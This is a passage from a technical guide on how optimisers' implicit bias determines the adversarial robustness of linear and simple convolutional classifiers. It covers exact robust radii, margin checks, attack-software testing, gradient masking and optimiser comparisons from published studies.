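A low ratio can come from an unfinished run or from an optimiser that does not match the attack. Ratios at several checkpoints help to distinguish the two. In an unfinished run of plain gradient descent, the shortfall multiplied by ln t should stay roughly constant, and in the table above it is 0.91, 0.98 and 1.01. With a mismatched optimiser, the ratio levels off below 1. For gradient descent on the two-point dataset, for example, the ratio against ℓ∞ attacks stays at 0.83 from the first step onwards.

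### Data, loss and penalty

If the data are not separable, the check ends at its first step because the corollary does not apply. Tasks that look alike can differ in separability. Ji and colleagues found that a linear classifier can separate handwritten 0s from 1s in their data without error, but not 3s from 5s. Without separability, the loss usually reaches its minimum at finite weights, and their direction depends on all the training points instead of only the nearest ones. With the inputs −4, −2 and 6, the weight stops growing at about 0.23 and the model misclassifies the point at −2. The formula for the worst perturbation still applies to such a model, but there is no positive best margin to compare it with.

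To reach the maximum margin, gradient descent needs a loss that falls fast enough as scores grow. Nacson and colleagues prove that it succeeds for a large family of losses that fall faster than any power of the score, and fails for losses with polynomial tails. On the dataset with eight copies, under the loss 1/s, where s is the score, the weights grow in proportion to the cube roots of 3t and 24t, so they keep the same poor direction, (1, 2), that this loss gave with an ℓ2 penalty. With the hinge loss of support vector machines and no penalty, gradient descent typically stops at finite weights that depend on where it started. Changing the loss does not fix the slow convergence either. With fixed steps, Nacson and colleagues found that exponential tails gave the fastest convergence in the family for which they could compute rates.

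Weight decay, a common setting that pulls the weights towards zero throughout training, also breaks the link between the optimiser and the maximum-margin solution. It amounts to a penalty of fixed strength, but the maximum-margin result for penalties holds only as the strength shrinks to zero.

### Mini-batches

Most training runs compute each gradient on a small random part of the data, called a mini-batch. Plain gradient descent tolerates this well. According to Li and colleagues, earlier work proved that it still reaches the maximum ℓ2 margin with mini-batches if the steps are small enough, with or without momentum. (Momentum replaces the current gradient by a running average of recent ones.)

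Sign gradient descent is much more fragile. Li and colleagues construct a separable dataset of two points on which it fails when it processes one point at a time. In one version, (1, −0.5) has label +1 and (0.5, −1) has label −1. The first point always moves the weights in the direction (1, −1), and the second always moves them in the direction (−1, 1). Starting from zero, the weights can therefore only be a multiple of (1, −1), and no multiple of (1, −1) classifies both points correctly, so the step sizes and the order of the data make no difference. On the full dataset, the algorithm adds the two gradients before taking the sign, and its first step goes in the direction (1, 1), which classifies both points correctly.

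This happens because the optimiser discards the size of each mini-batch gradient. Normalised gradient descent does too, so normalisation, which speeds up convergence on the full dataset, can lead to the wrong solution on mini-batches. In another construction, with one point per step, Li and colleagues prove that both methods converge to a direction that depends on how often each class occurs rather than on how far the points lie from the boundary.

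Strong momentum largely repairs the damage. If an epoch, one pass through the data, has m mini-batches, Li and colleagues guarantee a margin that approaches at least

γ − 2(1 − β)m(m² − 1)R

where γ is the best margin, β is the share of the old average that momentum keeps at each step, and R is the largest ℓ1 norm of any input. The guarantee is weak at ordinary settings. With m = 10 and β = 0.99, the subtracted term is 19.8R, while γ can never exceed 2R, so the formula promises nothing. Yet the method worked at these settings in an experiment with 200 points in ten classes. After 20,000 steps, normalised gradient descent with mini-batches of 20 had converged to the maximum-margin solution with β = 0.99, came closer to it with β = 0.5 than without momentum, and failed without it.

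In theory, variance reduction removes the problem by correcting each mini-batch gradient with the full gradient from the start of the epoch. Li and colleagues prove that steepest descent with this correction reaches the full-data solution at any batch size, although their bound on its speed is worse. They also point out that the earlier proof that Signum reaches the same solution at any batch size assumes training cycles through the same mini-batches in the same order, whereas most programs reshuffle the data.

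*Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* finds that when Adam trains on one example at a time, the norm in the margin depends on the data for general datasets. Nobody can therefore know before training which attack matches that norm.

### Adam in a one-layer model

Adam divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient, plus a small stability constant (10^−8 by default). While the gradients are much larger than this constant, every weight moves by nearly the same amount and Adam resembles sign gradient descent. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that full-batch Adam without the constant reaches the maximum margin associated with sign gradient descent in polynomial time if its steps shrink more slowly than 1/t. With the constant included, the gradients eventually become so small that it dominates the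 denominator, and Adam's updates become proportional to the gradient.

The classifier changes much later than the updates. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* calculates both times for full-batch Adam with shrinking steps. By the time the updates change, the weight vector is already long, so turning it takes a lot of movement, which now builds up only logarithmically with time. If the steps shrink as 1/√t, lowering the constant from 10^−4 to 10^−8 roughly quadruples the time until the updates change, but roughly squares the time until the classifier comes within a set distance of the best ℓ2 margin. In experiments on eight artificial datasets with a constant of 10^−11, the updates had become almost exactly proportional to the gradient when 83% of the ℓ2 margin gap between the two solutions remained.

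Even if Adam converges in the limit to the classifier that is most robust to ℓ2 attacks, the saved model can therefore be close to the classifier that is most robust to ℓ1 attacks. Computing the margin ratio in both norms shows which one the run has approached.

### Adam in deeper linear models

A deep linear network multiplies the input by several weight matrices in sequence. It can represent only the same classifiers as a one-layer model, but training adjusts the matrices separately, which can change the solution. Nacson and colleagues prove that gradient descent reaches the maximum ℓ2 margin at any depth, provided that the loss goes to zero and the directions of the weights and gradients converge. Extra layers slow it down only slightly.

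Adam's bias depends on the network's depth and the learning rate schedule. *Watch Your Step*, by Gronich and Vardi, studies learning rates proportional to t^α, where the rate is constant if α = 0 and shrinks if α is negative. For a network with L layers, it finds three regimes, separated at α = 1/L − 1 and α = 1/L − 1/2.

| Layers | Slow regime | Intermediate regime | Fast regime | Regime of a constant rate |
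|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α < 0 | 0 to 0.5 | α > 0.5 | Intermediate |
| 2 | α < −0.5 | −0.5 to 0 | α > 0 | Intermediate |
| 3 | α < −0.67 | −0.67 to −0.17 | α > −0.17 | Fast |
| 10 | α < −0.9 | −0.9 to −0.4 | α > −0.4 | Fast |

In the slow regime, Adam's running averages keep up with the gradient, its steps resemble those of sign gradient descent, and it tends towards a large ℓ∞ margin. For the intermediate regime, *Watch Your Step* proves the same tendency only under the assumption that the gradient's direction converges to a limit with no zero entries. Whether the result holds without this assumption is an open question. A tester who relies on this result should check the logged gradients for entries that vanish relative to the others.

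In the fast regime, the squared gradients shrink so quickly that the early ones dominate Adam's running average for the rest of training. Each parameter then keeps a fixed step scale that reflects the start of the run, so different starting weights can lead to different final directions, even on a fixed dataset of two points. *Watch Your Step* concludes that deep linear networks have no universal margin bias in this regime, which includes every depth above two at a constant rate. It proves that if every run ends at a stationary point of some fixed convex function of the weights, among weights that give each training point a score of at least 1, then that function must be constant. This rules out every squared norm, and so every margin in the usual sense. For networks with a single unit per layer, the result also rules out non-convex functions.

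Each run is still biased towards a large margin in a weighted ℓ2 norm, but the weighting comes from the run's early gradients, so nobody knows it in advance.

These results assume that Adam is a continuous process with a stability constant of zero, that the model comes to classify all training points correctly, and that its loss goes to zero. For models with several layers, they guarantee only a stationary point of the margin problem, which may not be its best solution.

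The ℓ∞ margin in *Watch Your Step* is named after the norm of the weights, so in a one-layer model it protects against ℓ1 attacks, not ℓ∞ attacks. In a deeper linear model, the norm covers the entries of all the matrices, so a tester should multiply the matrices into a single weight vector and compute the margin ratio for that vector.

### What to record about a training run

A later tester can repeat the check and trace a low ratio to its cause if the developer keeps the following:

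- The training inputs and labels exactly as the optimiser received them, after any scaling, centring or addition of a constant feature.
- The loss function and the strength of any weight decay.
- The starting weights and the random seed.
- The optimiser with all its settings, including momentum and, for Adam, the stability constant and both averaging rates.
- The batch size, and whether the program reshuffled the data or cycled through fixed batches.
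- The full learning rate schedule, any normalisation of the steps, and the number of steps.
- Checkpoints at widely spaced times, such as 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 steps, each with its loss, its full-data gradient and its margin in the claimed norm.
- The final weights, the best margin that the solver found, and an upper bound that confirms it.

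## Computing the strongest attack exactly

The margin of a saved model describes only the training point nearest to the decision boundary. For a linear model, a tester can compute the same kind of distance at any input. This is the robust radius, the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction there:

robust radius = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖∗

An attacker with budget ε can change the score by at most ε‖w‖∗, so no attack method can bring the score to zero with a perturbation smaller than the radius.

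The worst perturbation for each norm reaches this limit exactly. For the earlier weights w = (3, −4) with b = 0 and a new input x = (2, 0.5), the score is 6 − 2 = 4, which gives these radii:

| Attacker | Dual norm of w | Robust radius | Perturbation that brings the score to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 7 | 0.571 | (−0.571, 0.571) |
| ℓ2 | 5 | 0.800 | (−0.48, 0.64) |
| ℓ1 | 4 | 1.000 | (0, 1) |

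Any slightly larger step in the same direction changes the answer. A lemma in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) gives the smallest perturbation for every ℓp norm with p ≥ 1. For p = 3, the radius at this input is 0.716.

The worst-case loss is just as easy to compute. A theorem in *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (2024) states that, for any norm and any convex loss, the largest loss in the perturbation set occurs at one of the two extreme scores, w·x + b plus or minus ε‖w‖∗. For the logistic loss and an ℓ∞ attacker, *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) gives this loss as ln(1 + e^(−y·w·x + ε‖w‖₁)). If the true label at (2, 0.5) is +1, the loss is 0.018 without an attack and 0.474 under the worst attack with ε = 0.5.

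### Several classes

A linear classifier with more than two classes computes one score per class and answers with the highest. To replace the winning class c by class j, an attacker has to close the gap between their scores. The gap is itself a linear score with weights w_c − w_j, so the two-class formula gives the distance to class j. The robust radius is the smallest of these distances:

the minimum over j ≠ c of (f_c(x) − f_j(x)) / ‖w_c − w_j‖∗

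*Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) derives a lower bound on the radius of any classifier with smooth scores and shows that the bound is exact for linear classifiers. *DeepFool* (2015) gives the matching ℓ2 attack, which moves the input straight to the nearest class boundary.

The nearest class is not always the one with the second-highest score. Suppose class A has the weights (3, −4) and a score of 4 at (2, 0.5), and there are two competitors:

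| Competitor | Weights | Score | Gap to A | ℓ∞ distance | ℓ2 distance | ℓ1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | (0, 0) | 0 | 4 | **0.571** | **0.800** | 1.000 |
| C | (2.5, −7) | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.714 | 0.822 | **0.833** |

C has the higher score, but B is nearer for an ℓ∞ or ℓ2 attacker. A tester who checked only C would report an ℓ∞ radius of 0.714, which is too high. Attack software can have the same problem. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) describes a faster version of its FAB attack for models with many classes. This version targets the class with the second-highest score and tries others only if the user allows restarts.

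### Inputs with a valid range

Many inputs must stay within fixed limits, such as 0 to 1 for pixel values. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020), which introduced AutoAttack, includes only valid inputs in the perturbation set. The plain formula ignores these limits. Its radius is still safe, but it can be too small because the perturbation it is based on may produce an invalid input.

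Suppose that in the two-class example the first feature has to lie between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1. The second feature is at 0.5, so it can rise by only 0.5, which lowers the score by 2. The attacker has to get the other 2 points from the first feature, which must fall by 0.667. Simply clipping the unrestricted attack, meaning that every feature outside its range is moved back to the nearest limit, does not always find this solution:

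| Attacker | Plain formula | Exact radius within the range | Smallest ε at which the clipped attack works |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 0.571 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| ℓ2 | 0.800 | 0.833 | 1.111 |
| ℓ1 | 1.000 | 1.167 | never |

Clipping does not weaken the ℓ∞ attack, because each feature has its own budget. In the ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks, the features share one budget, and clipping leaves part of it unused. The ℓ1 attack puts its whole budget on the second feature, so after clipping it never lowers the score by more than 2, however large ε is.

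Hein and Andriushchenko solve the restricted problem exactly for all three norms, in about the time it takes to sort the features. Their ℓ∞ method moves all features by the same amount and holds each one fixed once it reaches its limit. The ℓ2 method does the same with steps proportional to the weights. The ℓ1 method uses up the feature with the largest weight first, then the next largest, and so on. Each method stops when the score gap reaches zero, and with several classes the tester repeats the calculation for every competitor. (The last step of the printed ℓ∞ algorithm has its signs swapped, but the lemma behind it is correct.)

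Sometimes no valid input changes the prediction. If the first feature had to stay between 1.5 and 2, the lowest possible score would be 4.5 − 4 = 0.5, and the prediction would withstand perturbations of any size.

### Stable predictions and correct predictions

*Getting A-Round Guarantees* (Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2022) calls a certified radius sound if no perturbation within it changes the prediction, and complete if every larger radius contains a perturbation that does. The linear formula meets both conditions in exact arithmetic, but rounding can make the computed radius slightly too large.

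Neither condition involves the true label. If the true label at (2, 0.5) were −1, the model would be wrong there, and the ℓ∞ radius would still be 0.571. The certificate would then prove that the model gives the same wrong answer at every input less than 0.571 away.

A signed radius, y(w·x + b)/‖w‖∗, accounts for correctness. It is positive when the model is right and negative when it is wrong, and its smallest value over the training set is the margin. Robust accuracy at ε is the share of inputs whose signed radius is greater than ε. Suppose ten test inputs have these signed radii:

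−0.9, −0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.571, 0.7, 0.8, 1.1, 1.5

Accuracy without an attack is 80%, because eight of the ten values are positive. Robust accuracy is 50% at ε = 0.5 and 30% at ε = 0.75. A tester who dropped the signs would get 60% and 40%, because they would count the input at −0.9, whose prediction is stable but wrong.

One pass over the data gives robust accuracy at every ε. Projected gradient descent needs a new run for each ε, which is one reason Croce and Hein designed FAB to search for the smallest perturbation instead.

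### Using the formula to test attack software

On most neural networks, nobody knows what the best possible attack would achieve, so it is hard to tell whether an attack failed because it was weak or because the model is robust. On a linear model, an attack with budget ε should lower y·f(x) by exactly ε‖w‖∗, apart from rounding, as long as no input limits interfere. If the drop is smaller, the attack's settings or code are at fault. A larger drop means the attack has left the perturbation set, perhaps because the program measures the perturbation in the wrong norm.

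Testing just above and just below the radius catches both kinds of error. At (2, 0.5), an ℓ∞ attack should fail with ε = 0.56 and succeed with ε = 0.58.

An attack can fail simply because it does not move the input far enough. Suppose a tester sets ε = 0.6 and runs 40 steps of size 0.01 from the original input. Each feature can move by at most 0.4, so the score falls by 2.8 instead of the possible 4.2, and the attack fails even though ε exceeds the radius. Auto-PGD, the gradient attack in AutoAttack, starts with a step size of 2ε, which is enough to cross the whole perturbation set. Its first step on a linear model should therefore reach the worst ℓ∞ perturbation.

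Using a step designed for a different norm is a harder mistake to notice. If an ℓ2 attack follows the sign of the gradient, as an ℓ∞ attack should, it lowers the score in the two-feature example by 4.95ε instead of 5ε, a loss of only 1%. With one weight of 10 and 99 weights of 0.1, the same mistake lowers the score by 1.99ε instead of 10.05ε. A good test model should therefore have very uneven weights.

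Widely used software contains such faults. *AttackBench* (2024) compares implementations of gradient-based attacks and gives each an optimality score for how close it comes to the best attack found. For ℓ1 attacks on CIFAR-10, the original Auto-PGD code scored 90.9%, and the version in the ART library scored 26%. The key difference was the number of random starting points, five in ART and one in the original. *AttackBench* also found many coding errors, including an attack that crashed unless its starting points fooled the model on every input. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) advises users to check an attack's implementation carefully before relying on it. A linear model is convenient for a first check because the tester can compare the attack with the exact answer instead of the best rival attack.

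### When the loss gradient vanishes

Long training on separable data can disable an attack that relies on the loss. The weights keep growing and the scores grow with them, but the robust radius does not, because it is the score divided by the size of the weights.

Multiply the weights in the example by 30, so that w = (90, −120). The score at (2, 0.5) is now 120, and the ℓ∞ radius is still 120/210 = 0.571. For a correctly classified input with score m = y·f(x), the logistic loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)). Its gradient with respect to the input is

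−y·w / (1 + e^m), which is close to −y·w·e^(−m) when m is large.

At m = 120, the factor e^(−m) is about 8 × 10^(−53). The smallest positive number in the usual 32-bit format is about 1.4 × 10^(−45), and anything below half of that rounds to zero. The factor rounds to zero once m exceeds about 104, so the computed gradient at m = 120 is exactly zero.

In that case, an attack that starts at the original input never moves. With ε = 0.6, the software counts the prediction as robust, even though the perturbation (−0.6, 0.6) lowers the score by 126, to −6, and changes the prediction. An attack on the score finds this perturbation in a single step, because the gradient of −y·f(x) is −y·w at every scale.

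An ℓ∞ attack uses only the signs of the gradient, so it works as well at a score of 100 as at a score of 1, then fails abruptly when the gradient vanishes. The score at which this happens depends on the program. It is about 17 in 16-bit arithmetic and about 745 in 64-bit arithmetic. Even in 32-bit arithmetic, the gradient can vanish at about 17 if the program represents the two classes by separate scores, w·x and 0. The gradient then contains the factor p − 1, where p is the predicted probability of the correct class, and the computer rounds p to 1.

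Random starting points can hide the problem in small examples. With two features and ε = 0.6, about 39% of random starts lower the score from 120 to below 104, where the gradient is no longer zero. With 784 features of equal weight, a random start typically moves the score only about 2% as far as the worst perturbation does, so restarts rarely help.

Fast convergence to the robust solution makes this failure more likely. On the dataset with one point at (1, 0) and eight copies of a point at (0, −1), gradient descent with steps divided by the loss reached 99% of the best margin after 209 steps. The scores of the training points were then about 103.5 and 105.5, near the 32-bit threshold of about 104. With plain gradient descent, the smallest score grows far too slowly to reach that threshold, but inputs much farther from the boundary can still have scores above it. A tester who relied on a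 loss-based attack could therefore mistake a numerical fault for the robustness that the theory predicts.

The same fault affects deep networks, where it is one form of gradient masking. Croce and Hein tested a published CIFAR-10 defence with a loss-based attack and measured 90.2% robust accuracy. When they divided the model's scores by a million, which changes no prediction, the same attack reduced robust accuracy to 12.9%, and FAB, which uses score differences, reduced it to 0.3%. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports robust accuracy for another model of 79.12% under a loss-based attack and 40.07% under a score-based one.

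For a two-class linear model, the simplest remedy is to attack the score directly. Dividing all scores by a suitable constant also works. Yu and colleagues choose the divisor at each step to minimise rounding errors in the gradient. With two classes, their formula gives a rescaled score gap of about 1.28. AutoAttack's DLR loss, which divides one score difference by another, is also unaffected by scale, but it needs the third-highest score, so it can't be used with two classes.

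### A stronger search or a larger perturbation set

A common objection is that a strong enough attacker can break any defence. The history of broken defences gives this some support. Athalye and colleagues refuted robustness claims that rested on failed attacks, and they needed only a better search to do so.

However, "strong" can refer either to the search or to the perturbation set. More computing time, more restarts and full knowledge of the model improve the search. For the original weights (3, −4) and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, the formula gives the lowest score that any search can reach at (2, 0.5), which is 4 − 3.5 = 0.5. The prediction therefore stays the same even if the attacker has unlimited computing power. Hein and Andriushchenko point out that such a guarantee holds for every method of generating adversarial inputs, and also for noise and sensor failures.

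The simplest attack succeeds with a budget of 0.6. This doesn't refute the claim for 0.5, because the larger budget allows a larger set of perturbations. But it is a good reason to ask whether real attackers would stay within the stated set. That depends on what they can change and how much effort or money that takes, which can't be determined from the model's weights.

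## Testing perturbations the optimiser did not favour

An attacker who knows which optimiser trained a linear model also knows which perturbations the model withstands best, and can avoid them. If coordinate descent has maximised the ℓ∞ margin, for example, a large change to one important feature is likely to work better than small changes spread over every feature. The attacker may not need the weights to work this out, because developers often publish the name of the optimiser. A test that stays inside the claimed perturbation set can't measure how much the attacker gains by going outside it.

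### Three optimisers on one dataset

Let v be a vector with 101 features, the first equal to 1 and the other 100 equal to 0.1. The training set contains v with label +1 and −v with label −1. The model has no intercept, and every optimiser starts from zero and minimises the exponential loss.

Both vectors yᵢxᵢ equal v, so the gradient always points along −v and each optimiser keeps its initial direction. Coordinate descent only ever changes the first weight, so it reaches a multiple of (1, 0, …, 0). Gradient descent reaches a multiple of v itself, and sign gradient descent reaches a multiple of (1, 1, …, 1). With these weights, the score at v is 1 for coordinate descent, 1 + 100 × 0.01 = 2 for gradient descent and 1 + 100 × 0.1 = 11 for sign gradient descent. Dividing each score by the dual norm of the weights gives the robust radius at both training points:

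| Optimiser | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ2 attack | ℓ1 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate descent | 1/1 = **1** | 1/1 = 1 | 1/1 = 1 |
| Gradient descent | 2/11 = 0.182 | 2/√2 = **1.414** | 2/1 = 2 |
| Sign gradient descent | 11/101 = 0.109 | 11/√101 = 1.095 | 11/1 = **11** |

The figures in bold equal the size of v in the attacker's norm, which no linear classifier without an intercept can exceed on these data.

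Each column compares the three models under one kind of attack. Against ℓ∞ attacks, the coordinate descent model tolerates perturbations 5.5 times as large as the gradient descent model does and 9.2 times as large as the sign gradient descent model does. Against ℓ1 attacks the order reverses, and the sign gradient descent model tolerates perturbations 11 times as large as the coordinate descent model does.

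An attacker can see from a model's row where it is weak only after dividing each radius by the best value in its column. Coordinate descent reaches 100% of the best possible ℓ∞ radius, 71% of the best ℓ2 radius and 9% of the best ℓ1 radius. In the same order, the shares are 18%, 100% and 18% for gradient descent, and 11%, 77% and 100% for sign gradient descent. An attacker can defeat sign gradient descent by lowering every feature of v by 0.11, which takes the score from 11 to −0.11. The same change lowers coordinate descent's score only from 1 to 0.89. Lowering the first feature by 1.01 defeats coordinate descent but leaves sign gradient descent with a score of 9.99.

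No other optimiser could remove this weakness, because on these data every linear classifier without an intercept has at most 18% of the best possible radius in at least one of the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms. Larger weights on the 100 weak features raise the percentage for ℓ1 and lower it for ℓ∞, and the two percentages are equal at gradient descent's solution.

The result in the last row does not depend on the exponential loss. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) proves that, under the squared loss, sign gradient descent started from zero on a single example x converges to weights proportional to the signs of x. With targets of +1 and −1, the two points here act as a single example, so the weights are again equal.

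### Equal budgets are not equally hard to withstand

The radii never decrease from left to right within a row. This is true of every linear classifier, because at equal ε an ℓ∞ attacker has the most options and an ℓ1 attacker the fewest. The 11 and the 0.109 in the last row therefore do not show that ℓ1 attacks are 101 times harder in practice.

The difference grows with the number of features. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and changing all of them by 8/255 produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 1.74 and an ℓ1 norm of 96. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) uses the customary CIFAR-10 limits of 8/255 for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1. The largest permitted ℓ∞ perturbation has an ℓ2 norm 3.5 times the ℓ2 limit and an ℓ1 norm 8 times the ℓ1 limit.

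A guarantee in one norm also implies weaker guarantees in the others. With 101 features, an ℓ∞ perturbation of size c has an ℓ1 norm of at most 101c, so sign gradient descent's ℓ1 radius of 11 implies an ℓ∞ radius of at least 11/101, or 0.109. Its actual ℓ∞ radius equals this minimum, and its ℓ2 radius is also the minimum that its ℓ1 radius implies. Coordinate descent's ℓ1 and ℓ2 radii are likewise the minimums implied by its ℓ∞ radius of 1. Gradient descent does slightly better, with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.182 where its ℓ2 radius implies only 0.141.

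### Gradient descent against adaptive optimisers

In *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods*, Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2023) looked for such differences in a regression task and in neural networks. They compared stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is gradient descent on mini-batches, with two adaptive methods, Adam and RMSProp. Both adaptive methods divide each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients.

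In the regression task, a linear model predicts a number from three features and is trained on the squared loss. Any three features can be written as a mixture of three cosine waves of rising frequency. The highest frequency is absent from every unperturbed input, so the model's weight on it has no effect on the ordinary error. Ma and colleagues call such a frequency irrelevant. An attacker can still add it to an input, and the prediction then changes in proportion to that weight.

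Gradient descent never changes the irrelevant weight, because the gradient has no component at that frequency. Sign gradient descent does change it, because replacing the three partial derivatives with their signs distorts the gradient and usually introduces a component at that frequency. Once the relevant weights are nearly right, the remaining steps no longer correct the error.

Ma and colleagues ran gradient descent and sign gradient descent on a task whose true weights were 5 and 10 for the relevant frequencies and 0 for the irrelevant one, and both brought the ordinary error close to zero. For a model with zero ordinary error, the worst-case loss under an ℓ2 attack of size ε is ε²/2 times the squared ℓ2 norm of the weights. This loss was 1.146 times as high for sign gradient descent as for gradient descent, within the predicted range of 1.04 to 1.15. The printed formula for the range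 wrongly uses the true weight of 5 in one numerator, and replacing it with 10 gives the stated range. The ratio implies that sign gradient descent gave the irrelevant frequency a weight of magnitude about 4.3, while gradient descent left it at its starting value of 0.02.

The task used only ℓ2 attacks, but the weights also determine the effect of ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks. Converted from waves back to features, the weights are about (10.0, 2.9, −4.2) for gradient descent and (8.2, 6.4, −5.9) for sign gradient descent. An ℓ∞ attack moves the sign gradient descent model's prediction about 21% further than the gradient descent model's, but an ℓ1 attack moves it about 18% less. The ordering is the same as in the three-optimiser table, although Corollary 1 does not cover this task because it uses the squared loss.

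Gradient descent's advantage here also depends on small starting weights. Gradient descent doesn't change the weight on an irrelevant frequency, so a large random starting value would stay in the final model. Starting from zero avoids this.

Natural images also contain frequencies that classifiers hardly need. Ma and colleagues removed more than half of the frequency components from training images, and the resulting networks still classified unmodified test images well. They then divided the frequencies into ten bands of equal size and added random noise to one band at a time. Noise in the lowest band reduced accuracy by similar amounts whichever optimiser had trained the network, but noise in higher bands reduced it much more for networks trained with Adam or RMSProp.

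For the main comparison, they trained networks on seven image datasets without adversarial training and averaged three runs. The table gives accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits:

| Test | SGD | Adam | RMSProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no attack | 90.2 | 90.7 | 90.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 attack, ε = 0.2 | 37.6 | 29.6 | 25.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ attack, ε = 2/255 | 21.3 | 13.9 | 14.0 |
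| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ attack, ε = 4/255 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| MNIST, no attack | 98.7 | 99.1 | 98.9 |
| MNIST, ℓ2 attack, ε = 1.0 | 66.3 | 54.7 | 50.0 |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ attack, ε = 0.1 | 31.5 | 8.8 | 7.3 |

SGD also did better in most of the other comparisons, including tests with momentum, with a speech dataset and with a fine-tuned vision transformer. There were small exceptions, such as on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, where RMSProp reached 28.9% and SGD 28.5% under the weakest ℓ2 attack.

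These results fit the linear theory, in which gradient descent is at least as robust as sign gradient descent to both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks when all the vectors yᵢxᵢ are the same, as in the example with v. But Ma and colleagues did not run ℓ1 attacks, the one type to which sign gradient descent should be more robust. Their results therefore can't show whether adaptive optimisers make networks less robust in general, or less robust to ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks but more robust to ℓ1 attacks.

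The gains are also small in absolute terms. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ∞ attack at half the usual limit left the SGD network with less than 1% accuracy, so choosing SGD does not replace adversarial training.

Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to the networks' Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast the output can change with the input. They computed an upper bound on each network's constant by multiplying the bounds for its layers, and SGD had the lowest bound on all seven datasets. However, the differences in the bound do not match the differences in accuracy well. On CIFAR-100, Adam's bound was only 4% higher than SGD's, but its average accuracy under perturbation was 45%, compared with 56% for SGD.

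Later comparisons are mixed, and several use random damage to the input instead of attacks. *Training Neural Networks with Optimal Double-Bayesian Learning* (2026) reports that SGD made fewer errors than Adam on noisy test data in four tasks, including detecting malaria cells. Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, tested image networks on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted photographs. SGD beat Adam on a convolutional network but lost to it on a vision transformer. Muon, a newer optimiser that evens out the strengths of the directions in each gradient matrix, had the best average on both networks.

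Which optimiser gives better robust accuracy can also depend on the architecture. *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* compares gradient descent and sign gradient descent on MNIST with ℓ∞ perturbations. With adversarial training, sign gradient descent gave better robust accuracy on new data in homogeneous networks (where multiplying all weights by a factor multiplies the output by a fixed power of that factor), but gradient descent did better in convolutional networks with bias terms. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) finds Muon competitive with SGD across several settings and ahead of AdamW, but behind SGD on vision transformers.

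Sign gradient descent is also only an approximation of Adam. *Watch Your Step* showed that Adam's bias depends on the learning rate schedule, so an attacker who knows only that a model was trained with Adam cannot be sure which norm to use and should test several.

### Convolutional networks and Fourier attacks

Architecture can change the favoured attack even when the optimiser stays the same. Faghri and colleagues show this for a two-layer linear convolutional network. The first layer slides a filter across the input, and the second computes a weighted sum of the results, with no nonlinear step between them. The network therefore computes a linear score, but gradient descent reaches different weights than it does in a one-layer model.

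The discrete Fourier transform explains why. It rewrites a vector as a list of coefficients, one per frequency. Each coefficient gives the strength and phase of the wave at that frequency. F(w) is this list for the network's combined weight vector w.

1. In the limit, gradient descent favours a small total of squared weights across both layers for a given score. The Fourier transform does not change this total.
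2. Convolution in the original features becomes multiplication in the list of frequencies. Each coefficient of w is therefore the product of one coefficient from each layer, apart from a possible change of phase.
3. If two numbers have a product of size c, the smallest possible sum of their squares is 2c. The smallest total of squared weights is therefore twice the sum of the sizes of the coefficients of w.

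Gradient descent thus favours a small ℓ1 norm of F(w). The dual norm is the size of a perturbation's largest Fourier coefficient, which Faghri and colleagues call the Fourier-ℓ∞ norm. They state in Corollary 2 that the network converges in direction to a classifier that is maximally robust to perturbations whose Fourier coefficients all have size at most ε.

The result holds for almost all linearly separable datasets, under conditions on the step size and the convergence of the weights. It applies to networks whose filters are as wide as the input and wrap around at the edges, unlike the small filters of ordinary image networks. For networks with more than two layers, the underlying theorem guarantees only a stationary point.

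This perturbation set allows large changes to a single pixel but only small uniform changes in brightness. In a greyscale image of 32 by 32 pixels, changing one pixel by 1 changes every Fourier coefficient by a magnitude of 1/32, whereas brightening every pixel by 1/32 changes only one coefficient, by 1. A model with a Fourier-ℓ∞ radius of 0.5 therefore withstands any change to a single pixel, even from black to white, but the radius does not guarantee that it withstands brightening every pixel by slightly more than 4/255.

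Faghri and colleagues designed an attack for this set. Each step works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input.
2. Take its Fourier transform.
3. Set the size of every coefficient to ε and keep its phase.
4. Transform the result back and add it to the input.

On a linear model, a single step finds the worst perturbation, which lowers y·f(x) by ε times the ℓ1 norm of F(w). For the earlier weights (3, −4) and the input (2, 0.5), F(w) is (−0.71, 4.95) and the score is 4. The radius is 4/5.66 = 0.71, and the worst perturbation of that size is (0, 1), which an ℓ1 attacker would also choose. On a nonlinear model, the attack needs several steps, and after each one it must shrink any coefficient of the total perturbation that exceeds ε. The printed pseudocode omits this projection, but the paper's appendix describes it.

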